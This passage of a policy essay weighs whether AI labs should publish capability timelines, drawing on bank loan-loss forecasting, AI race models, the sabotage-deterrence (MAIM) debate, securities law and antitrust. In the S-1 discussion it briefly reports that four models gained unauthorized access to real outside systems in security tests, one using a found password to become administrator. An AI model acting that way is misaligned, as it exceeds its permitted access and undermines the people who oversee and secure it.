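A regulator could copy the stress test more closely by choosing the date itself. It might ask every frontier lab what would be ready if automated AI research arrived in 12 months, and again if it arrived in 24. The answers would be easier to compare because every lab would face the same question, and no lab would have to reveal its own forecast. But the regulator wouldn't learn what the labs expect, and it could choose poor dates, as European supervisors chose a poor scenario in 2010.

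The comparison is weak in two other ways. Supervisors have data on many recessions and millions of defaults, whereas nobody has seen AI research become fully automated. The same bank capital can absorb losses on mortgages or bonds, but a filter that stops customers from asking about pathogens doesn't stop a spy from stealing the model.

### Loan-loss provisions, where banks publish their own forecasts

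Banks also forecast their own loan losses. Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard that took effect in 2018, a bank has to set aside money, called a provision, for the losses it expects on its loans. Under the older rules, banks waited for evidence that a loss had already happened, and after the 2008 crisis many people thought they had waited too long.

For a single loan, the calculation is roughly:

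expected loss = chance of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed

If a $1 million loan has a 2% chance of default and the bank would lose 40% of it in a default, the bank has to record a provision of $8,000. At first, the bank counts only defaults that could happen in the next 12 months. If the risk rises significantly, it has to count defaults over the rest of the loan's life.

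The chance of default depends on the economy, so the bank needs an economic forecast. IFRS 9 requires the provision to be an unbiased, probability-weighted average over a range of possible outcomes, not just the outcome the bank thinks most likely. Related disclosure rules require the bank to explain its assumptions and how it used forecasts. The rules don't prescribe a table of scenarios and weights, but many large banks publish one. Lloyds Banking Group in Britain, for example, has given weights of 30% each to a good, a central and a bad scenario and 10% to a severe one. It has also shown what its provision would be if each scenario were given all the weight.

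Suppose a bank expects to lose 100 in a mild slowdown, 160 in a recession and 300 in a severe recession, and later becomes more pessimistic:

| Scenario | Loss | Original weight | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild slowdown | 100 | 60% | 40% |
| Recession | 160 | 30% | 40% |
| Severe recession | 300 | 10% | 20% |
| Provision | | 138 | 164 |

The original provision is 60 + 48 + 30 = 138, and the revised one is 40 + 64 + 60 = 164, or 19% more. The loss in each scenario is the same, but the bank has changed its view of how likely each scenario is. A reader who saw only the two totals couldn't tell whether the weights had changed or the loans had gone bad.

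Readers who disagree with the bank's probabilities can also use the table to calculate their own provision quickly. For example, probabilities of 40% for the mild slowdown, 30% for the ordinary recession and 30% for the severe recession give a provision of 178.

A bank can still manipulate its weights a little. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the severe recession to the mild slowdown lowers the original provision from 138 to 118, which adds 20 to profit before tax, and nobody can prove that the right weight was 10%. But auditors examine the assumptions, and a bank whose forecasts are always more optimistic than its rivals' will have to explain why. Banks publish these weights in their regular accounts while the forecasts still matter, whereas some central banks withhold their staff's forecasts for years.

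Banks such as Lloyds publish the probabilities they assign to bad outcomes, knowing that competitors will read them. A rival can learn the bank's unemployment forecasts without learning how it chooses its borrowers or prices its loans.

An AI company could fairly object that it would give away more than a bank does by publishing the same kind of table, because a bank forecasts national unemployment while the company would be forecasting the date of its own next breakthrough. If a lab raised its probability of a breakthrough next year from 10% to 40%, rivals would learn that something in its research had gone well.

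### The same table for a safety budget

Suppose Northgate, the invented company, has to build the 60-person-year safeguard from the earlier staffing example. It weights each of the three possible dates for the dangerous capability, then becomes more worried about an early date, just as the bank became more worried about a severe recession.

| Capability arrives in | Staff needed to finish in time | Original weight | Revised weight |
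|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 20 | 60% | 40% |
| 15 months | 48 | 30% | 40% |
| 6 months | 120 | 10% | 20% |
| Weighted average | | 38 | 51 |

The change in weights raises the average by a third. If Northgate published the table every six months and its safety team didn't grow, outsiders could ask why.

But Northgate shouldn't just hire the average number of people. A team of 38 would need about 19 months to finish, so it would be late if the capability arrived in six months or in 15. The original weights put the chance of that at 40%. A team of 48 would cut it to 10%. On the revised weights, even 48 people would have a 20% chance of being late, and only the full 120 would remove that risk, assuming so many people could work on the safeguard at once.

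A bank can set aside the average loss because its provision is only the first layer of protection. In the severe recession, the bank loses 300 against a provision of 138, and its capital covers the other 162. The stress test checks whether it has enough capital for that. A lab whose safeguard is half built when the capability arrives has no such reserve, unless it is willing to pause. A table for a safety budget would therefore need one more line than the bank's, giving the number of people actually at work. With 38 in that line, anyone could see that Northgate had accepted a 40% chance of being late, and could ask what it planned to do if it was late.

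## How publication could affect rivals and governments

If Northgate published the table in which it accepts a 40% chance of being late, rival labs and foreign intelligence services would read it along with regulators and biosecurity experts. A rival that learned how close Northgate was might cut back its own safety work to catch up. A government that feared falling behind might sabotage Northgate, and a thief might learn when to break in. These dangers depend on different facts and on different parts of what a company publishes.

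### Whether rivals would cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known mathematical version of the fear about rivals. It models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.

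A winning team with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building an AI that works, which is worth 1 to the team, and a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its enmity. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The paper compares three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. In each condition, it looks for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

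To see how knowledge can do harm, take two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 1, and let both know both numbers. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, it would score 0.7, and the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.5. The second team would rather have nearly an even chance of success than lose and get nothing. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its own safety until the other team has nothing to gain by undercutting it. That happens at 0.3, the size of the gap between them. In general:

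leader's safety level = gap in capability ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

When each team knows only its own capability, the leader can't adjust its safety level to the size of its lead. With two teams and full enmity, each team sets its safety level at half its capability, so this leader, with a capability of 1.5, chooses 0.75 however far behind its rival is.

| Second team's capability | Chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability | Chance of disaster if both teams know both |
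|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (close behind) | 25% | 70% |
| 0.5 (far behind) | 25% | 0% |

In the model, openness raises the risk of disaster when the teams are close in capability and lowers it when they are far apart. If capabilities can range from 0 to 2, the average risk over all possible pairs is 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know both. But if capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, which makes cutting corners matter more, and enmity is 0.5, openness lowers the average risk from 78% to 67%.

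Armstrong and colleagues stress that the danger is lowest when teams know nothing. In the same two examples, the risks are then 0% and 50%. This result is barely relevant to publication, because a lab with a forecast to publish has already seen that forecast.

The model also leaves out much of what people argue about. In the model, nobody outside the race can punish a team for skimping on safety, whereas advocates want companies to publish dates largely so that outsiders can apply pressure. The model's teams also learn each other's exact capabilities, which is far more than a rival could learn from "10% by March 2028 and 50% by June 2029." The team with the highest score always wins, so the leader has to respond to even the smallest threat.

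Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that last assumption. In their version two states compete, and the one with the higher score is only more likely to win:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead))

Decisiveness measures how much a small lead matters. At a decisiveness of 2, a lead of 0.2 gives a state a 60% chance of winning. At 10, the same lead gives it an 88% chance. A state can gain 0.2 by cutting its safety level by 0.2, so it is much more tempted to do so when decisiveness is 10.

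When luck also affects who wins, openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive. In the paper's main example, secrecy becomes safer at a decisiveness of about 6, where a state with a lead of 0.2 wins roughly 77% of the time. Below that level, two states that know they are close gain little by cutting corners, so they mostly stop. Under secrecy, a state that thinks it is weak keeps taking risks.

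Nobody has measured how decisive the race between AI labs is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and highly decisive in the final stretch. This complicates publication, because people outside the labs need a date most when the capability is near. A confident date could also make the race seem more decisive than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states that foresee rapid progress to believe that small leads matter more, and they warn that unfounded hype could raise the risk for this reason. If they are right, an honest range that allows for much later dates should do less harm than a single near date.

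The authors illustrate the model with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. The authors think credible Soviet figures might have prevented that race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite had the opposite effect. It showed what the Soviet Union could do, the gap was small, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race.

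These cases show that the mechanisms are possible, but they were chosen as illustrations, and other explanations also fit. South Africa's neighbors probably couldn't have built nuclear weapons even if they had known. In the missile case, Khrushchev boasted publicly, so it is as much a warning against boasting as against secrecy.

The leading AI labs are probably close together, the situation in which openness is most dangerous in both models. But they already know they are close, because they can test each other's released models within hours and hire each other's staff. A published date would mainly give them information about unreleased models and research plans, and its effect would depend on what they had assumed before. If a rival thought Northgate was a year away and Northgate published a middle estimate of 30 months, the rival would have less reason to hurry. A lab that already works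 as fast as it can could speed up only a little, although it could still move people and computing power from safety to research.

A company that is behind may not rush to take risks either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of risky technology races, finds that when competitors are only moderately hostile, a laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

Voluntary publication would probably give rivals a skewed picture, because they would see the alarming short timelines but not the reassuring long ones. A lab with a short timeline has a commercial reason to advertise it, while a lab with a long one has a reason to keep quiet.

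### How foreign governments might respond

If a company published a near date and a foreign government believed it, that government could strengthen its defenses, put diplomatic or economic pressure on the company's home country, speed up its own AI program, or attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of AI far beyond human ability, because they would see such control as a threat to their survival. They could do this by methods ranging from covertly spoiling a training run to physically damaging a data center. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argues that states could manage it to deter reckless development, somewhat as nuclear weapons deter war.

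*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) names fully autonomous AI research as a step that would clearly justify disruption. Anthropic's "as soon as early 2027" and OpenAI's March 2028 target both concern automated AI research, so a foreign defense ministry that accepted the MAIM argument could read either date as when a rival expects to cross a red line.

A rival government might not care that a private company wrote the timeline. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from DeepMind, which was owned by an American company. The analysts treated a private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

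A simple calculation shows when a date could matter. Put the harm a government expects from losing the race at 100, the chance that sabotage would prevent it at one in two, and the cost of the attempt, including retaliation, at 20. Sabotage is worthwhile if

chance that the rival succeeds × 0.5 × 100 > 20

which means a chance above 40%. If the government's own analysts say 30% and a lab credibly publishes 60%, the lab has just made an attack look worthwhile. If the lab publishes 15%, it has made one look less so. But if the attempt would cost more than 50, no date could justify it, because even certain success by the rival gives a benefit of only 50.

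An open attack on a country with nuclear weapons would probably be very dangerous for the attacker. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Karl Mueller, another contributor, notes that cyberattacks and quiet sabotage can be cheap and hard to trace. A published date is therefore more likely to change a state's decision about deniable sabotage than its decision about missile strikes.

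Research on nuclear weapons suggests that governments act on estimated dates. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches a rival's weapons program and waits to attack until the rival seems about to succeed. Bas and Coe report that a program's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explain most of what happened between countries seeking the bomb and the states that might have attacked them. They also find that better monitoring can encourage proliferation.

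The date when leaders expect powerful AI is only one of the beliefs that could affect whether they attack a rival. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, also considers how large a shift in power leaders expect, whether force would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable anyway. Drawing on that paper, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 430* that people in AI policy are caught in a trap, because the better they persuade leaders that powerful AI will change the world, the more likely those leaders may be to attack a rival over it.

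Critics of MAIM doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the United States and China can't see each other's progress well enough. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake it for a sprint toward superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new algorithm that put China ahead. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also point to unclear red lines and poor visibility. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons, and that relying on such threats could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

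Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of the race with or without their proposal, and that transparency and verification would reduce them. So people on both sides of the MAIM debate mostly agree that governments are safer when they understand each other's progress. But none of them proposes that companies publish expected dates, and a company's own statement is not verification. A lab that was close to success and feared sabotage would have a strong reason to publish a late date. Foreign governments would know this, so they might discount late dates and believe early ones. In that case, publication would alarm them more easily than it would reassure them.

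It is harder to tell whether uncertainty restrains governments or provokes them. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states don't know what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more open race could be more stable. Brundage thinks speed itself leads to cut corners and accidents. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language page with an abstract of one of its papers, allows for both effects. Uncertainty could increase the pressure for preventive action, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or near the danger is. A credible near date would remove some of their doubt about the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence especially important if there is substantive evidence that catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is imminent, though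 it warns that deterrence itself risks military escalation. A well-supported forecast could be part of that evidence.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and his at the low end. They also point out that before attacking, a rival has to believe that AI can deliver overwhelming power, that the United States is about to get it, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. A company's forecast is relevant only to the second belief. Governments can address the third through commitments and diplomacy, whatever companies publish.

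### What each item reveals

How much a rival, a government or a thief could learn depends on which details a company publishes with its date.

| Published item | What a rival or foreign government learns |
|---|---|
| A date or a set of probabilities | Roughly how soon the company expects to succeed |
| A sharp change in the probabilities | That something in its research or plans has changed |
| The reasoning behind them | Score trends for unreleased models, computing plans and promising research directions |
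| Time needed to finish a safeguard | How long a known weakness may last |
| A capability date beside a later security date | When a valuable model may exist with weak protection |

A date alone wouldn't help a rival choose a training technique. It might persuade the rival that the goal is achievable, but the rival's own researchers will already have a view on that.

The reasoning is much more revealing, even in small amounts. Suppose Northgate explains in December 2026 that it expects to succeed once it has ten times its present computing power. From this and the June 2029 date, a rival could work out that Northgate plans to increase its computing power tenfold in 30 months, doubling it about every nine months. The rival could use that to plan its own purchases or bid for the same chips. If Northgate added that half the expected gain came from a new way of training models, the rival would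 know to look for new training methods.

Protecting the reasoning is therefore sensible, but that doesn't justify withholding the probabilities, except where a sudden jump would give away a breakthrough.

Publishing both the capability date and the security date raises a more difficult problem. Suppose Northgate also announces that its security upgrade will be ready in September 2028. Its forecasters give the capability a 10% chance of arriving by March 2028 and a 50% chance by June 2029. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, the capability has about a 26% chance of arriving before the upgrade. A spy agency could concentrate its efforts on the months before September. Mueller thinks China might prefer to let American companies lead and then copy or steal their work, so theft may be a more realistic danger than an attack.

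Readers need the same two dates to judge whether Northgate's plan is adequate, so the company can't hide the gap from thieves without also hiding it from everyone who might press it to close the gap.

Published dates would help criminals and weaker states more than well-resourced nations, which have more ways to find out the dates anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most labs as "remarkably lax" and think well-resourced nations could get at the labs' information. An intelligence service that can steal a model can probably read the private forecast as well, and would be trying to get in whatever the date. Details of what the upgrade fixes would help any attacker, and readers can mostly check the schedule without them.

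### What silence costs, and how little the record shows

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Shane Legg have all given dates in public, where rivals and foreign officials can read them, so a company's silence doesn't keep dates from them. A formal forecast would add probabilities and make clearer what the dates refer to. It might also be more credible, particularly in California, where a company risks a penalty for misleading the public about catastrophic risk. A more credible forecast would be more useful to people preparing for the capability, but it would also alarm a nervous government more.

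When a lab keeps its forecast secret, rivals can also imagine the worst. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. The American program went ahead partly because nobody could rule out German success. Soviet spies learned about the program despite its secrecy, and probably sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. A lab that hides its forecast may likewise keep it from legislators and biosecurity experts but not from the best-funded foreign agencies.

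Governments could do some of their preparation without a timeline. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, urge the United States to prepare for advanced AI whatever course it takes, partly by making its AI industry more resilient. Stronger cyber defenses, for example, would be useful in either 2027 or 2035. But a government can't do everything at once, and a legislature that expects a dangerous biological capability in two years should fund different projects from one that expects it in ten, because a project that takes five years to build would be finished too late to help the first.

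Mueller still wants governments and companies to avoid overselling the military potential of advanced AI. He argues that leaders' beliefs about its arrival matter more for stability than how fast it is really coming. He also doubts that the US government could calm expectations much, because companies seeking investment have strong reasons to raise them. A modest forecast from a company would partly address his concern, but a bold one would add to the problem even if the company sincerely believed it.

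There is little evidence that past timeline statements changed anyone's investment or policy. The clearest historical reactions followed demonstrations, such as Sputnik, or boasts about existing weapons, such as Khrushchev's about Soviet missiles. The AI case that Arnold cites also involved a release rather than a prediction. The Chinese company DeepSeek shocked financial markets and surprised American officials in January 2025 when it released a capable and unusually cheap model. Investment has risen since AI executives began naming near dates, but it would probably have risen anyway as the models improved and earned more money. Neither race model uses data on whether labs cut safety work after a rival announced a date. To find out, researchers could compare labs' testing times and safety staffing before and after OpenAI announced its March 2028 target in October 2025, but labs publish too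 little about either.

There is also weak evidence of governments not reacting to a published forecast. In March 2025, Anthropic publicly told the US government that it expected Nobel-level AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Nearly a year later, Mazarr judged that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a sudden, decisive moment. American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Their views may have changed since. The near date from a leading lab didn't provoke an attack, but it also doesn't seem to have convinced either government that it had little time to prepare.

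## Investors, courts and competition law

Anthropic addressed its March 2025 forecast to the US government, but investors could read it too, and companies have different incentives with each audience. An early date helps a company raise money and recruit people who want to work on the breakthrough, while a late date weakens the case for regulation and for expensive safeguards that might go unused for years. Any company that gives a date also has to consider who could sue over it.

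### One date for two audiences

Suppose Northgate's forecasters favor mid-2029. Stating a date one year earlier is worth 10 to the company in cheaper capital, and stating a date one year later is worth 8 in lighter regulation. If management speaks to each audience privately, it can tell investors 2028 and officials 2030, and gain 18. Even if the risk of exposure creates an expected loss of 5 for each false date, the company still gains 8.

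If Northgate has to publish one date for everyone, moving it a year earlier gains 10 with investors and loses 8 with officials. The net gain of 2 is less than the cost of 5, so Northgate does better to publish the honest date.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons analyzed this effect in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989). They showed that two audiences may believe a public statement that neither would have believed in private, because a lie that helps the speaker with one audience hurts the speaker with the other. They also found cases where a second audience makes an honest speaker less believable. A lab might give the AI Office a frank date in confidence but a vaguer one if it knew investors were reading, which is an argument for keeping some reporting private.

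Publishing one date works best when the two audiences give a company about equally strong reasons to shift it in opposite directions. Just before a share sale, an earlier date might be worth 30 to Northgate instead of 10. Northgate would then gain from publishing 2028 even after the regulatory loss and the risk of exposure (30 − 8 − 5 = 17). Sometimes both audiences give a company reason to shift the date in the same direction. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic asked the government for more electricity for AI and tighter export controls on chips, and a near date strengthens those requests as well as a pitch to investors.

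A company also has to give everyone the same kind of date, because if it gives investors its target and officials its forecast, it can tell them different years without lying to either.

Once a company's shares trade publicly, a US rule called Regulation FD generally requires it to tell the public anything material it tells selected investors or analysts. This makes it harder to keep private versions of its timelines. The rule doesn't cover what the company tells regulators, but it could be fined for giving a misleading answer to a formal request from the AI Office.

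### What Anthropic's filing says about dates

Several American frontier labs now belong to companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, have done so for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI is still private and has delayed its initial public offering (IPO) to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

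Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, has a risk section of about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The filing warns that models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also says, in passages quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), that Anthropic's models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research, and that the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline."

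None of these warnings comes with a date or a probability. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, while in the filing the company says only that AI "could" pose such a risk. The prospectus does mention the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese account of the filing. An investor who looked up the roadmap would find the phrase "as soon as early 2027."

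Investors have good reason to want more than that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop," meaning recursive self-improvement, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. On that reading, the plan starts to work roughly when research is automated. American courts judge whether an uncertain event is material, meaning important to investors, by weighing its probability against its size. Even a 10% chance of automated research within a year could be material for a company with this plan.

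That doesn't oblige the company to publish the forecast. US securities law doesn't require companies to disclose everything material, although their filings must discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to affect the business. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over pure silence, though they can still sue over half-truths. A lab therefore takes on more legal risk by saying something about its timeline than by saying nothing.

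### The safe harbor for forecasts

Congress tried to reduce that risk in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a safe harbor, or legal protection, for forward-looking statements that turn out to be wrong. A company can defeat a private lawsuit if it identified the statement as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could make the outcome different. It can also win if investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

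The company needs only one of these defenses. Many courts have therefore protected forecasts that came with good warnings, without asking what executives privately believed. But judges may decide that a warning isn't meaningful if it hides a problem the company knew about. SB 53 is stricter on this point because its exception requires good faith.

It is unclear how well an AI timeline fits the act's definition, which covers financial projections, management's plans for its products and operations, and the assumptions behind them. "We aim to build an automated researcher by March 2028" is plainly a plan. "We think there is a 30% chance that a model will be able to help build a biological weapon by 2028" is neither a plan nor a financial projection, so a company would have to argue that it is an assumption behind one. Northgate could strengthen that argument by publishing the forecast as part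 of its product or safety plan. The act does not protect a statement about the present, such as "our security upgrade is on schedule," even in the same sentence as a forecast.

The safe harbor also excludes IPOs, and it applies only to companies that already file regular reports with the SEC.

| Where Northgate gives its date | Does the 1995 safe harbor apply? |
|---|---|
| A blog post while it is privately held | No |
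| The prospectus for its IPO | No |
| An annual report or call with analysts after it has listed | Yes, if it meets the conditions |
| Any of these, if the SEC brings the case | No, because the safe harbor covers only private suits |

The prospectus is the riskiest of these places to publish a timeline, because Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a material false statement in it without showing that the company meant to deceive them. An older SEC rule, Rule 175, still protects certain forecasts in filed documents unless the company lacked a reasonable basis or didn't act in good faith. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts showing that it lacks the basis a reasonable investor would expect. Northgate would be exposed to such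 a claim if it published the 2029 date without mentioning that its own forecasting team had rejected it.

Anthropic's November statement that it had met its automated-research threshold was in an IPO prospectus, so the 1995 safe harbor doesn't cover it. The company didn't say which future models it meant or when it expected them, and a cautious lawyer would probably have advised leaving those details out. But Anthropic may equally have been protecting its research from rivals, so it's impossible to tell from the wording which concern mattered more.

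Now that Anthropic is listed, it can use the safe harbor for new statements. Fear of shareholder lawsuits is therefore a weaker excuse for vagueness in the company's next annual report than it was in the prospectus.

### Forecasts or boilerplate

The 1995 act let researchers test whether companies say more when they have less to fear from lawsuits. In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001), Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson compared technology companies' forecasts before and after the act. The companies published more forecasts afterward, and the forecasts didn't become less accurate. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied 827 class actions over disclosure and found that companies tended to tell investors less after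 being sued.

Both results suggest that the threat of lawsuits discourages forecasts, at least of ordinary things like earnings. Earnings forecasts come due within months and investors expect them, so a company that stops giving them attracts attention. Nobody yet expects an AI company to publish capability dates, so its silence attracts less attention, and the threat of lawsuits is probably more likely to deter it from publishing them.

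The problem with warnings is that a company can easily add more. Courts don't accept just any warning. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a federal appeals court declined to dismiss a suit against a medical products company because its warnings might have left out the main risks it knew about at the time. But a company can respond by listing every risk it can think of. Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate and thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in its own, which Mills calls "unusually candid."

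Each of them has a point, because the filing is much more precise about the past than about the future. Mills reports that the filing describes how four models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests, including one that used a password it had found to become an administrator. The law encourages this imbalance. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for presenting a privacy failure as a hypothetical risk after the company had discovered a real one. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to insist on describing past incidents, but hardly any reason to insist on estimating the probability of future ones.

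A range with stated probabilities should be safer to publish than a single year. If Northgate gives a 10% chance that the capability will arrive by March 2028 and it arrives that February, the outcome doesn't prove the forecast false. Investors would have to show that Northgate believed something else or had no reasonable basis for the number. If the company publishes only "2029", they could argue that it ruled out earlier dates. Lawyers can still object to probabilities because a precise number is easier to compare with internal documents, but that precision also makes the forecast useful to readers.

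### The lawsuit over the slowdown

A company worried about shareholders may want to wait until its rivals publish too, or to agree on a common forecast with them. This raises questions of competition law, as the labs' public statements about slowing down already have.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing progress so that safety could keep up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs, who hope to represent paying subscribers across the country, argue that the leaders' exchange was an illegal agreement among competitors and that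 slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees at several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. According to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. The July statement may be weak evidence because its signers were asking the government to support a global slowdown, and US law generally protects joint requests to the government.

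The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. The Supreme Court has held that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough by itself, because each may have reached the same decision independently. Four executives who publicly endorse an idea haven't obviously promised each other anything. The claim would be stronger if their companies then slowed down at the same time.

If the plaintiffs did prove an agreement, the companies couldn't rely on safety alone to justify it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defense from a society of engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because it feared that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court said in effect that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. An AI company would have to show that its agreement helped competition, for example by making products that customers could trust.

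Amodei had foreseen the problem. According to Huamani, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between labs. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

Regulators could also issue guidance on what labs may discuss, without creating a formal exemption. Guidance would be quicker and would leave the law intact for cases where labs use "safety" as a cover for limiting competition. In 2014, for example, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks without raising antitrust concerns.

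But guidance only describes what the agencies intend to do. It doesn't stop customers from suing, as these four did, and customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Protection from private suits would need a basis in statute. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense for actions they take under certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. Without a statutory defense, a lab's lawyers might not let staff join a discussion of timelines, even if the agencies had issued guidance.

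### When rivals may exchange forecasts

When competitors exchange information, American courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition, unless the exchange is part of a price-fixing deal or something similar. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a case about oil companies sharing salary data, a federal appeals court looked at how concentrated the market was and what kind of information the companies had shared. Sharing is more suspect when the information is current or about the future rather than old, and when it gives figures for a named company rather than averages. The court also worried that the companies had kept the data from their employees, because public information is more likely to help competition.

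By these tests, labs that privately exchange their expected dates run a real risk. There are few labs, the information is about the future, and the date a lab expects to reach a capability may reveal roughly when a product will be ready. A lab that learned its rivals were two years away could relax its efforts, which is the harm the subscribers allege.

For many years companies could follow a simpler test. The Justice Department and the FTC wrote it in the 1990s for hospitals and doctors exchanging prices and wages, but other industries used it too. The agencies would normally leave an exchange alone if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed to each statistic. The test also required that no company account for more than 25% of a statistic and that nobody be able to work out an individual company's figures.

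Suppose a research institute wanted to publish an average of frontier labs' forecasts under this test:

| Design | At least five contributors? | None above 25%? |
|---|---|---|
| Four labs, equal weights | No | Yes, at exactly 25% each |
| Five labs, equal weights | Yes | Yes, at 20% each |
| Five labs, weighted by computing power at 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% | Yes | No |

Only the second design passes, and it would fail if one lab dropped out. The three-month condition fits forecasts badly because, unlike a price from last spring, a forecast made then with a middle estimate of 15 months is still about next year. The agencies also warned that exchanges of future prices were very likely to be anticompetitive, so waiting three months might not have satisfied them.

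The Justice Department withdrew the test in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Justice Department officials argued that modern data analysis lets competitors learn a lot from old or combined figures. That September the department sued Agri Stats, a company that compiled detailed reports for meat processors, so hiring a third party doesn't rule out a lawsuit. Withdrawing the test didn't make such exchanges illegal, but labs no longer had a set of conditions they could meet in advance. The five-lab average would still be easier to defend than direct talks.

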